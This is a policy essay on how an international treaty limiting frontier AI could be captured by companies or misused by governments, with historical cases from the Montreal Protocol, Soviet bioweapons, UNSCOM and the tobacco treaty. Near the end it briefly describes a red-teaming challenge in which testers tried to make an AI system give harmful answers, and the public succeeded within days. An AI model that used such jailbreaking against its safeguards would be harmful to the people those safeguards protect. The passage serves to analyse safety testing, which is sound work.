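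An override is not always capture. The Mexican loan arguably did what the IMF exists to do, because it helped to contain a financial crisis. Sparing an ally from conditions that other borrowers had to meet would be a clearer case of capture. Both kinds of override are hard to detect from the outside. Comparing a treaty with its earlier drafts can reveal a favour written into the text, but not a phone call in which a great power asks the Director-General to delay an inspection.

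### The Montreal Protocol

The American company DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont resisted most regulation for more than a decade, but in 1986 it began to support international limits. The next year governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1988 DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether.

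DuPont stood to gain from the change. CFCs were cheap, old products that many companies could make, and they brought in only about 2% of its revenue. Substitutes would cost more and need expensive research, which favoured large chemical companies. But hardly anyone would buy a more expensive substitute while CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont needed a ban to create the market. Historians disagree about how much this mattered to the company compared with its fear of lawsuits and of stricter rules that applied only in the United States. On the least flattering account, DuPont was doing what Syngenta did with its pesticide.

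The treaty still worked. Its members have phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 condition in the 2060s. DuPont profited from the rule, but this was not capture, because the rule served the public interest. Independent scientists had found the damage and traced it to CFCs, and governments tightened the limits as the evidence grew. DuPont's support helped because the company no longer had a reason to lobby against the limits.

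Private interests distorted parts of the Montreal Protocol. Chemical companies and their customers sought and won long deadlines for phasing out some substitutes that were themselves mildly harmful to ozone. The United States won exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide popular with strawberry growers. In 2005, when rich countries were supposed to have stopped using it, the exemptions covered more than a third of what American farmers had used in 1991. This was probably weak capture, and the protocol was still worth having.

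An AI limit would lack some of the protocol's advantages. DuPont could replace a banned product with one that did the same job, but a developer barred from training a larger model has no harmless equivalent to sell. The closest substitute is a smaller model for a specialised use, such as designing drugs, which is unlikely to satisfy investors who have paid for frontier AI. Scientists can also measure the ozone layer directly. Nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous the next AI system would be, so it would be harder to tell whether a company's preferred threshold also served the public.

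### Which of these conditions does AI share?

Capture came more easily where the regulated companies held most of the expertise. Regulators depended on banks to explain the banks' risk models, and on pesticide makers for safety data. The makers of CFCs also knew more than governments about substitutes, but researchers outside the industry understood the harm, and many of the companies that bought CFCs were looking for alternatives. AI poses the same problem as banking. Governments have begun to test models themselves, which helps, but they still depend on developers for access to the newest ones.

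Public attention also mattered, and Lall's account of Basel III shows that demands for strict rules can be weakened once it fades. After the financial crisis of 2008, the leaders of the G20 countries took charge of bank regulation and demanded much more capital. Once growth resumed in 2010, the details went back to the Basel Committee. The large banks' lobby claimed that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut output by 3.1% by 2015. Although this was about eight times the Committee's own estimate, the Committee settled on modest increases. AI gets plenty of attention now, but a treaty might have to last for decades, and revising a threshold in its fifteenth year would attract about as little attention as revising a bank's risk weights.

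Public attention also does little to prevent capture when the people paying attention want different things. Lall draws on the political scientists Walter Mattli and Ngaire Woods, who argue that open meetings are not enough. The people a rule harms must also know how it harms them, have allies with money and technical skill, and broadly agree on how to regulate. Campaigners against CFCs could unite behind a ban. Critics of AI companies are more divided, so a company could usually find some of them on its side. Some want to stop frontier training, some care more about discrimination and privacy, and some think safety rules are themselves the main danger to competition.

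Money gave outsiders influence over several of these bodies, either through the budget, as may have happened at the IMO, or through aid to members. No treaty yet limits AI development, but under the MIRI draft the two-member council would set the budget, and the United States and China would presumably pay most of it. Either country could then pressure the technical body by paying late, as the United States has done at the UN.

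The condition governments could most easily control is who sits on their delegations. The tobacco treaty requires its members to protect their health policies from the industry, while the IMO leaves the choice of delegates entirely to each country. The practice in AI is currently closer to the IMO's. Company representatives attended the Council of Europe's negotiations as observers, and six companies signed the White House accord alongside the president. A government negotiating a compute threshold would want engineers on its team who had managed very large training runs, and nearly all of those engineers work, or used to work, for the companies being restrained.

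## Could a government use a treaty to cheat, spy or tighten control at home?

A government that belongs to a treaty can use its membership as cover for a forbidden programme, collect intelligence through inspections, or cite an international duty to justify restricting its own citizens. Governments have done all three under other agreements, and an AI treaty would offer some of the same opportunities.

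### Breaking a ban from the inside

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran what was probably the largest germ-weapons programme in history. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and Britain proposed a separate treaty to ban such weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then settled the final wording with the United States. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the two governments dropped on-site inspections and a ban on research from the British draft.

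*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to build a new generation of germ weapons to between 1969 and 1971, so Soviet leaders had probably made it before they signed the convention in April 1972. The new programme would use genetic engineering to make strains better suited to war than the natural germs used in the older one. Soviet biologists, whose science had fallen behind, promoted the military uses partly to get genetic engineering into the country's laboratories. The official papers are still secret, and Zilinskas relied mainly on former employees who lacked the clearance to know about decisions at the top. The programme's existence is therefore much more certain than the leaders' reasons for it.

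Besides five military sites, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on biological weapons under cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and a supposedly civilian drug-making organisation called Biopreparat. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that outsiders learned the full scale only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992. Senior Russian officials have since gone back to saying the programme was purely defensive.

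The convention made this easier because it gave members no effective way to pursue their suspicions. They could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. When anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the United States could not make them open the nearby military laboratory. Yeltsin later acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak.

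Soviet leaders may have believed that the United States was cheating too. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes an American deception campaign in the late 1960s, which falsely implied that the United States had a secret germ-weapons programme. The campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. The lack of inspections made Soviet cheating easier to hide and left Washington, which kept the treaty, unable to prove that it had stopped.

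The MIRI draft has the inspections that the germ-weapons ban lacked, but the American and Chinese vetoes over challenge inspections resemble the Soviet veto. Governments would also find it easier to disguise military work as civilian. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and states do not want to give up the civilian ones. The same data centre could serve hospitals by day and an army at night without any change to the building.

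### Inspectors who were also spies

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify that it did. Governments lent the commission many of its experts. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its office in Baghdad. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises a March 1999 Washington Post report that the technicians had hidden antennas in this equipment, which picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM did not know about this, and the messages had nothing to do with its search for banned weapons.

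The White House refused to comment on that report, but the Clinton administration had already confirmed another operation, which intercepted the coded radio traffic of Iraq's security services. This one had a proper purpose, because those services helped to hide the weapons. They also guarded Saddam Hussein, the former inspector Scott Ritter told American television in remarks reproduced by the Global Policy Forum. According to the Arms Control Association, newspapers reported in January 1999 that the United States had used what it learned about the services to help choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998. If so, an operation that began as part of the inspections became misuse when American officials passed the results to the air force.

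The spying reports made UNSCOM harder to defend. Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, found officials worried that the uproar would endanger the UN's other disarmament work. But the reports were only one reason UNSCOM collapsed. The Arms Control Association's *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* also points to Iraq's refusal to meet its obligations and a widening split in the Security Council. The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, and no successors arrived for almost four years.

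UNSCOM's past and present heads denied knowing about the hidden antennas, but even an honest director cannot stop misuse that he doesn't know about. In March 1999 a UN panel recommended that the commission use UN employees instead of borrowed experts wherever possible, and its successor did so. Under the MIRI draft, on-site inspectors would instead come from the United States and China, the two governments with the most to gain from seeing inside a foreign data centre.

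### Why a state with nothing to hide might refuse

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as evidence that it still had weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that Iraq was protecting Saddam. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings of his meetings, officials discussed whether agreeing to an inspection request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with his palaces or his bodyguards.

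Coe and Vaynman think arms control in general is rare because the monitoring needed to catch cheats also reveals things that help an enemy. Sometimes the least transparency that would catch cheats is more than the parties can safely allow.

Suppose the inspected state would gain 30 from a secret breach if nobody noticed and lose 20 if inspectors caught it. Cheating has no expected benefit once the chance of getting caught reaches 60%. The inspecting state gains 10 from keeping the deal, but its inspectors also learn about the other state's defences. The value of an attack therefore starts at zero and rises by 2 for every ten percentage points of detection. Once detection passes 50%, the inspecting state would rather attack, so no level of inspection prevents both cheating and an attack. If a better procedure halved what inspectors learned by accident, an attack would never be worth more than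 10, and any detection rate from 60% upwards would work.

"Attack" here can mean anything costly that one state does to the other, from air strikes to an arms race. In the formal model, the inspected state can also expel the inspectors and then arm, so the deal must be good enough to deter this too. Surprisingly, if monitoring revealed nothing except breaches, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. On this view, states fail to agree because inspections are dangerous rather than because they distrust one another.

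The history of arms control fits this fairly well. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors, since a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections, because factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers. Britain refused inspections, partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it did not want France to find out. In the 1970s, the superpowers could limit missiles in fixed silos because they could count them by satellite.

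Mobile missiles were harder to monitor. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors would see its stealth technology. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 provided for more limited inspections. Inspectors would watch what came out of one factory on each side, and the United States devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

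Even with the theory, it can be hard to tell a real security worry from an excuse. Soviet generals had objected to inspections for years on security grounds, but by the mid-1980s the political leaders had decided that the generals mostly wanted to hide waste and incompetence. A government that disliked an AI treaty for commercial reasons could make the same objection, and outsiders would find it hard to disprove. Coe and Vaynman also chose which episodes to examine, though the arms races involved account for nearly 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

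### What would inspectors learn in a data centre?

The danger of inspecting AI depends on what inspectors need to see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the options, and Scher later worked on the MIRI draft. In the simplest option, inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that no chips were removed. This would reveal how much computing power a country had and where, which would help an enemy choose targets but not build a better model.

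Checking what the chips are doing exposes more secrets. Inspectors could rerun part of a company's declared work to check that it matched the records, but they would need the company's code and data. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that all sides trust, but admit that such a place would be hard to create. A less intrusive method would restrict the connections between groups of chips so that they could be used to answer users' questions but could not efficiently join in a large training run. Inspectors would have to examine the hardware but not the code, so this method, like the missile sensor, would let them check one fact without exposing other secrets.

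Inspecting AI models could spread the technology a treaty is meant to control, because an inspector could copy a model's weights. These are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Missile inspections did not pose this problem, because a country still had to build any missile its inspectors saw. Some chips already have secure enclosures that could let two sides run an agreed test on a model without revealing their secrets to each other. But Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined government, and thought most of the methods they examined needed years of research.

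Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that an AI treaty would be easier to reach while private companies still own most of the data centres. They expect inspections to be less threatening where civilian firms run the sites, few other secrets are kept there and the press is free. Each military or intelligence contract an AI company signs brings more secrets into its data centres. Inspections would be most threatening if governments took over frontier development, because inspectors would have to enter state laboratories.

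A strict limit would also need closer inspection than a loose one. Coe and Vaynman note that a country allowed a hundred nuclear weapons gains little from hiding one more, while a country allowed none gains a great deal. Similarly, a secret training run that used 200 units of computation would be twice a limit of 100 units, but 200 times a limit of 1 unit. The MIRI draft's low limit would therefore require more access for inspectors, which would create more opportunities for spying.

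Governments would not all have the same opportunities to abuse inspections. American and Chinese inspectors would work in each other's data centres, so each government could retaliate if the other abused its access. French and Indian companies would host inspectors from both countries, but their own governments could send none in return. Wasil and colleagues observe that governments will probably accept more transparency if they think the danger is greater. A country without frontier laboratories might worry less about AI than about giving two great powers the right to enter its data centres.

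### Breaches that the capital did not order

A treaty can also fail because officials inside a country don't carry it out. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would halt work on the most powerful systems for 20 years and put independent national regulators in charge of the halt. The regulators could stop training runs, withdraw licences and even dissolve companies, but the plan assumes they can act against their own governments' wishes.

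In China, a regulator usually can't act independently of the political leadership. The government set up an electricity regulator in the early 2000s to oversee the state power companies independently, then merged it into its energy administration in 2013. In 2020 the authorities stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin and shortly after its founder had publicly criticised regulators. There were reasonable worries about the company's lending, but the timing suggests that politics mattered too. An AI regulator with so little independence could be very strict with a company that had displeased the leadership and very lenient with one that the leadership wanted to succeed.

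Local officials may have their own reasons to ignore violations. They win promotion by bringing in growth and investment, and a successful AI laboratory brings both, as well as prestige. The speech-recognition company iFlytek has long had strong support in its home province of Anhui, and poorer Guizhou has built much of its economic plan around data centres. A provincial government might delay a visit by inspectors from the capital or help the company prepare for it.

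China's effort to cut air pollution is a worrying precedent, though also a mildly encouraging one. In 2013 the national government began a five-year campaign against smog, but some officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and put off enforcement to protect local factories. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the provinces. The central government prevailed once it cared enough, but it needed several years to get its orders obeyed, even though it wanted cleaner air.

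China's civil nuclear industry has done better, even though it has no independent regulator. Its safety and atomic energy bodies both answer to ministries under the Communist Party, but they have technical expertise, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some of the country's civilian sites alongside them. An AI treaty could require competent staff and records that foreigners can check. China could provide both, but it would not agree to a regulator independent of the Party. Violations would still be hard to interpret, because a training run that officials in Anhui had hidden from Beijing would look the same to Washington as one that Beijing had ordered.

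Much of this applies to the United States as well. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had designed to be independent of the president. States compete for data centres too, and more than thirty offer tax breaks. Memphis treated Musk's company xAI somewhat like Hebei treated its factories. The company ran dozens of gas turbines at its data centre there without an air permit. The county health department treated them as temporary and in July 2025 granted a permit for 15 of them.

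How a treaty failure would come about, and how long it would last, would differ between the United States and China. US federal agencies employ their own inspectors, so a governor could not easily keep them out of a data centre. Environmental groups photographed the Memphis turbines from the air and threatened to sue, which would be much riskier in Hebei. But American companies can sue too. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so a developer could delay a compute limit in court for years. The United States might breach a treaty slowly and in public while its own government was unable to stop it.

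### International duties as cover for repression

In the cases discussed so far, the victims of misuse were other states. A government can also use an international duty against its own people, which goes beyond avoiding parliament's control in the way Wolf described. The clearest cases come from rules on crime and terrorism.

On 28 September 2001, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which required every country to make terrorism and its financing serious crimes and to report on its progress, but did not define terrorism. In 2009 Ethiopia passed an anti-terrorism law whose preamble cited the need to enforce UN and African Union agreements. In 2012 a court sentenced the journalist Eskinder Nega to 18 years in prison under this law. The prime minister, Meles Zenawi, told parliament that his government had copied the law word for word from the best American and European models.

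Ethiopia had already jailed Eskinder on other charges after the disputed election of 2005, so it did not need the UN's help to imprison journalists. The resolution gave the government a respectable reason for doing so, and a defence against foreign critics whose own governments had voted for the resolution.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, gave governments a similar opportunity. In October 2001 it told countries to review their rules on charities, which it called particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists. Countries that ignore its standards risk being put on its "grey list", which makes banks more cautious about dealing with them. The task force criticised Turkey's controls in 2019, and in December 2020 the Turkish parliament passed a law that was supposedly meant to stop the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The law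 let the interior minister suspend the staff of associations under investigation for terrorism, a charge that Turkish prosecutors had brought against many human-rights activists.

That was misuse by the task force's own standard. In 2016 it had dropped its claim that charities were especially vulnerable, and it later urged Turkey to concentrate on the organisations at real risk. It put Turkey on the grey list anyway in 2021. The 2016 correction came 15 years after the original rule and could not repeal the laws that governments had passed in the meantime.

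A government can use Interpol, the international police organisation, to pursue people abroad. It can ask for a red notice, which is a request to police worldwide to find and provisionally arrest a fugitive. Interpol's constitution forbids it to act in political cases. In November 2018 Thailand arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer who had fled Bahrain and had refugee status in Australia, after Bahrain obtained a red notice against him. Interpol cancelled the notice within days because its rules protect refugees from the country they fled, but Thailand held him until February 2019.

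The dispute over the UN Convention against Cybercrime is about misuse that critics expect, not misuse that has already happened. Russia started the process, and the General Assembly adopted the text in December 2024. Members must help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. In some countries such crimes include criticising the government or having a same-sex relationship, so human-rights groups and technology companies opposed the convention. Its defenders answer that police need evidence from abroad to catch fraudsters and child abusers, and that a member can refuse a request it thinks is meant to persecute someone for their political opinions. During the final talks Iran tried to delete a clause that forbids using the convention to suppress human rights, but lost by 102 votes to 23.

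Governments could stretch these rules because the key words were vague or covered too much. A compute threshold is harder to stretch, because a government could not plausibly call a newspaper a training run. But the MIRI draft would also restrict research into better training methods, which would give prosecutors more discretion. Much ordinary work in mathematics and computer science could make training more efficient, so a government that wanted to silence a scientist could search their papers for something forbidden.

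### Why torturers sign a treaty against torture

Signing can even help a repressive ruler whom everyone expects to break the treaty. Dictatorships that torture more have been more likely than other dictatorships to sign the UN Convention against Torture. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2010), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, propose that rulers sign to frighten their opponents.

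The UN Convention against Torture can hurt a dictator, mainly after he loses power. Its members must prosecute or extradite a suspected torturer found on their territory, which limits where a former dictator can safely live. After Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet was arrested in London in 1998, Britain's highest court allowed his extradition only for torture committed after Britain ratified the convention in 1988. A ruler who signs the convention and keeps torturing is therefore betting that he will stay in power. His opponents conclude that he will fight hard to keep it, and may give up.

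The signal works only if the penalty is neither too small nor too large. Suppose a determined ruler has a 10% chance of losing power and a hesitant one has a 50% chance, and that either would gain 3 units of benefit from looking determined.

| Penalty for a fallen ruler who signed | Average cost to the determined ruler | Average cost to the hesitant ruler | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | Both, so signing reveals nothing |
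| 10 | 1 | 5 | Only the determined ruler |
| 40 | 4 | 20 | Neither |

Hollyer and Rosendorff tested the idea on 129 authoritarian regimes between 1985 and 1996, 74 of which never belonged to the Convention against Torture. Before signing, regimes that later signed were about 15 percentage points more likely than the others to fall into the worst category of a three-point torture scale, though this difference was only borderline statistically significant. Signatories were also about half as likely to lose power at any given time as similar regimes that had not signed.

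The survival result does not show that signing kept anyone in office. Hollyer and Rosendorff acknowledge that rulers who would have clung to power anyway would also be the ones who signed. The result was no longer statistically significant when they counted ratifications instead of signatures. Their 2010 draft claimed that torture fell after a regime signed, but in the published version the theory no longer predicts whether it falls or rises. A frightened opposition gives the ruler less reason to torture, but the fear of prosecution gives him more reason to stay in power by any means, including torture.

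The political scientist James Vreeland has a simpler explanation for why dictatorships that torture more also sign more treaties. Dictatorships that allow opposition parties torture more because more people defy the limits on dissent, and they sign more treaties because the parties press them to. Hollyer and Rosendorff object that opposition parties would have no reason to press for a treaty that did not restrain the government. But the parties might still want the publicity, or simply hope the treaty would work.

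The theory would not fully apply to AI treaties. An AI treaty's penalties would fall on the country immediately, through lost access to chips, rather than on a ruler after his overthrow. Defying them might still show strength at home, as some observers thought North Korea's 2009 nuclear test was meant to do. But a signature is still weak evidence that a government intends to comply, even when breaking the treaty would bring serious penalties.

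### What an AI treaty would hand to governments

A government enforcing a treaty like MIRI's would need considerable powers over its own companies and researchers. The table lists the main ones, with a possible misuse of each and something similar that governments already have.

| Power | Why the treaty needs it | Possible misuse at home | What governments already have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of large chip clusters | To find computing power that could break the limit | Putting pressure on universities or firms that the government dislikes | Sales and export-control records |
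| Licences for training runs | To check a run before it starts | Approving friends and refusing critics | China's security reviews of AI services before public release |
| Limits on research | To stop better methods from undermining the threshold | Prosecuting troublesome scientists | Secrecy orders and controls on exporting technical knowledge |
| Secrecy about inspections | To protect weights and trade secrets | Hiding favours or abuse from legislators | Official-secrets laws |

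The chip register would be the least intrusive, since almost no private citizen owns enough chips to appear in it, whereas financial surveillance reaches anyone with a bank account. Few organisations would need a licence, which makes licensing less worrying to me, but it could still matter to a free press and opposition parties if they came to depend on models from a few licensed companies. Secrecy would make every other abuse harder to find.

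Exempting a government's own armed forces would be more dangerous than any of these. The MIRI ceiling applies to everyone, but governments wrote defence or national-security exemptions into both the Council of Europe's convention and the EU's AI Act, and would probably ask for one again. An exemption would make cheating easy, because a ministry could move a forbidden project to a military site. It would also shift power at home towards the executive. If companies and universities had to stop at the limit while the army continued, the executive would have the only advanced AI in the country, and courts, journalists and opposition parties would have nothing comparable.

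Exemptions of this kind do not always lead to abuse. The inspection rules under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel a submarine, and no state has yet used this to make a bomb. But few countries have wanted nuclear submarines, so this record may not predict how states would use a similar exemption for AI, which every major military wants.

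Governments can do most of these things without a treaty, and a ruler who wants to jail a computer scientist can already find a charge. China makes companies register their algorithms and pass a security review before they offer a chatbot to the public. In 2023 President Biden used a Cold War defence-production law to order American developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump cancelled the order in 2025.

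This reply is strongest for authoritarian states, and weaker where the law still restrains the executive. In the United States, for example, a treaty could help a president get licensing powers that Congress had refused. A treaty can also give a government the help of other governments. Bahrain needed Thailand's help to have a footballer arrested in Bangkok. Under an AI treaty with similar duties to cooperate, a government might report an exiled researcher for forbidden work on training methods and ask the country sheltering her to seize her computers.

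## Which treaty designs make capture harder, and at what cost?

The powers a treaty gives governments would be less worrying if they ended when the danger did. But somebody has to decide when the danger has ended, and both those who want the limits lifted and those who profit from them have reason to influence that decision.

### When should the limits end?

In the July 2026 workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke looked for a model in eight arms-control and environmental agreements, counting the ozone convention and its Montreal Protocol as one. None sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a single country may leave. START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet strategic arsenals, ran for 15 years and let either side leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme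 interests. The Washington Naval Treaty let a country withdraw without giving a reason, and one country's notice ended the treaty for every member.

A relaxation condition is a condition which, once met, loosens a treaty's limits. Finke imagines a compute threshold that rises in steps as the parties meet such conditions, until it no longer restrains anyone. A good condition would have four properties, which Finke ranks in this order:

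1. Accuracy: it reflects whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it.
2. Preservation of sovereignty: it leaves a country some way out if its view of the risks changes.
3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the parties have met it.
4. Precedent: something similar has worked in an earlier treaty.

The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they expect large economic gains once development is safe. The US and Chinese governments don't sound that frightened now, and less frightened governments would care more about being able to leave a treaty.

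Finke rated seven candidates by judgement, not measurement.

| Limits loosen when | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty names no condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed period ends | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A country withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
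| The parties have set up a joint AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Safety research and society's defences have progressed enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| The parties meet a condition they agree on later | Depends on the condition | High | Depends on the condition | Medium |

If the treaty sets no condition for ending, the general law of treaties lets the parties end it by unanimous consent. Anyone who wanted to keep the limits would then need only one government to block termination. If the treaty instead runs for a fixed period, the limits lapse unless the parties renew them. Developers who expected them to lapse could prepare large training runs in advance, and everybody would know when to lobby over renewal.

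Both supporters and opponents of the limits could easily corrupt a test based on incidents. Finke points out that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. A company that wanted them lifted could also hide its own incidents. One database lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, so investigators might struggle to pick out a staged one. A few years with few incidents under the limits would also be weak evidence about the safety of larger models built afterward, so Finke's "medium" rating for accuracy seems generous.

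The MIRI draft lists a globally monitored AI project among its conditions for ending the treaty. If the project had to include a particular country, that country could keep the treaty's limits in place by refusing to join. Governments that wanted the limits lifted quickly could set up a token project and declare the condition met.

Progress in safety is the most accurate test for when to lift the limits, but the hardest to write into a treaty. The parties could ask a council of experts whether doing so would make a catastrophe much more likely. But governments might weigh the risks differently from the experts, and would resent having to obey them. The parties could instead give the council narrower problems to judge, like the prize problems in mathematics, but a developer could solve the stated problem without making its systems safe.

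Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers to ten questions. They often succeeded on some, but nobody succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed all ten within five days. A company that could choose the testers, or how long they had, might therefore pass a test its system should fail. Opponents of relaxing a treaty's restrictions could also demand a scientific consensus and then fund dissenters to prevent one.

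Finke leaves the choice of safety test open and recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing the limits, subject to the parties' approval. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. The precedent is the 1985 ozone convention, which promised research and left binding limits to a later protocol. Finke would impose the limits on AI first, because AI is developing much faster than ozone loss did.

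### How quickly should a country be able to leave?

Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could resume development after the notice period in time to stay ahead. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed in *Exit, No Exit*, so roughly a quarter allow a faster exit.

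There is a good argument for requiring longer notice before a state withdraws. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019) cites Koremenos's finding that treaties tend to have longer notice periods when their members are tempted to cheat, as members of an AI treaty would be. The Paris climate agreement forbade withdrawal for three years and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but these rules delayed its exit until November 2020. It was out for only 107 days (Huikuri 2023). With four months' notice, it could have left by October 2017 and stayed out for more than three years.

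A treaty could let members leave on four months' notice when an outsider is catching up and require two years' notice otherwise. Someone would have to judge whether the outsider was catching up, and a government eager to leave would contest the answer. Countries already disagree about such withdrawals. North Korea said in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because of American hostility, and many members still do not recognise its withdrawal. Finke would drop the exit clause if every country able to build frontier AI had joined.

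States would also bargain over how much notice they must give before withdrawing. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, argues that a state that expects to grow stronger gives up more by accepting a treaty that is hard to leave, so it will ask for an easier exit or a larger share of the benefits. If China expected to overtake the United States in AI, it might insist on a short notice period even if it had no plan to cheat.

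### Votes, appointments and money

A voting rule that makes a decision harder to buy also makes it easier to block. Suppose a council has 15 members, as in the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, and five of them already want to raise the compute threshold.

| Votes needed | Further votes the five must win | Members needed to block the change |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 |
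| 15 | 10 | 1 |

A unanimity rule makes it hardest for a developer to get a threshold raised, because every voting member must agree, but easiest to prevent any change, because a single objection is enough. The consensus rule in the MIRI draft also makes it easiest to prevent change.

The Montreal Protocol offers a compromise. If its members cannot agree by consensus to tighten the limits on a listed chemical, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the rest. An AI treaty could require separate majorities of the countries with frontier developers and those without, so that neither group could rewrite the limits to suit itself. But the United States and China might refuse to join without individual vetoes. Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, expects powerful states to demand special voting rights before they contribute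 more than their share.

Secret ballots would make votes harder to buy, since the buyer could not check how a country had voted. They might have protected some of the governments that the United States threatened over the shipping framework. But they would also stop citizens from finding out how their own government had voted.

The technical body needs some protection from the council that appoints its head. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, and threatened to withhold its contribution to the budget. The United States accused him of mismanagement, while he attributed the campaign to his efforts to bring Iraq into the convention. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get the job back.

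A director appointed for a single long term would not have to worry about reappointment, and the treaty could allow dismissal only for proven misconduct. A levy on AI chips could fund the body, or members could pay two years in advance, so no government could shut it down by paying late. These protections would also shelter a director who was incompetent or already captured. Helfer notes that governments sometimes threaten to leave an organisation to bring it back to its proper work. In the 1970s the United States gave notice that it would leave the International Labour Organization, which it thought had become too political. The organisation stood to lose a significant share of its funding, and changed its policies partly in response.

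### What the tobacco treaty did about conflicts of interest

A 1998 legal settlement in the United States required tobacco companies to make many of their internal documents public. An expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) reviewed them, and its report, *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000), found that the companies had worked for years to subvert WHO's campaign against smoking, usually without anyone noticing. They had placed their own consultants in WHO posts and lobbied delegates from developing countries, according to CBS News' *WHO Slams Big Tobacco's Global Tactics*. They had also tried to divert WHO money from tobacco control and turn other UN agencies against its policies, as Tobacco in Australia recounts.

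One of the most important of the committee's 58 recommendations, according to WHO's *Tobacco control* (2001), was to check prospective experts and advisers for conflicts of interest. The tobacco treaty, which took effect in 2005, went further by requiring members, in Article 5.3, to protect their health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry" (quoted in *Tobacco industry accountability*). The timing suggests that the WHO's experience helped produce the article, the first of its kind in any treaty.

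The article is a single sentence, and it applies only "in accordance with national law". In 2008 the members agreed on more detailed guidelines. Under these, officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation requires it, and in public where possible. Governments should refuse the industry's help in drafting laws and any voluntary agreements with it. A similar rule for AI would have forbidden the White House accord.

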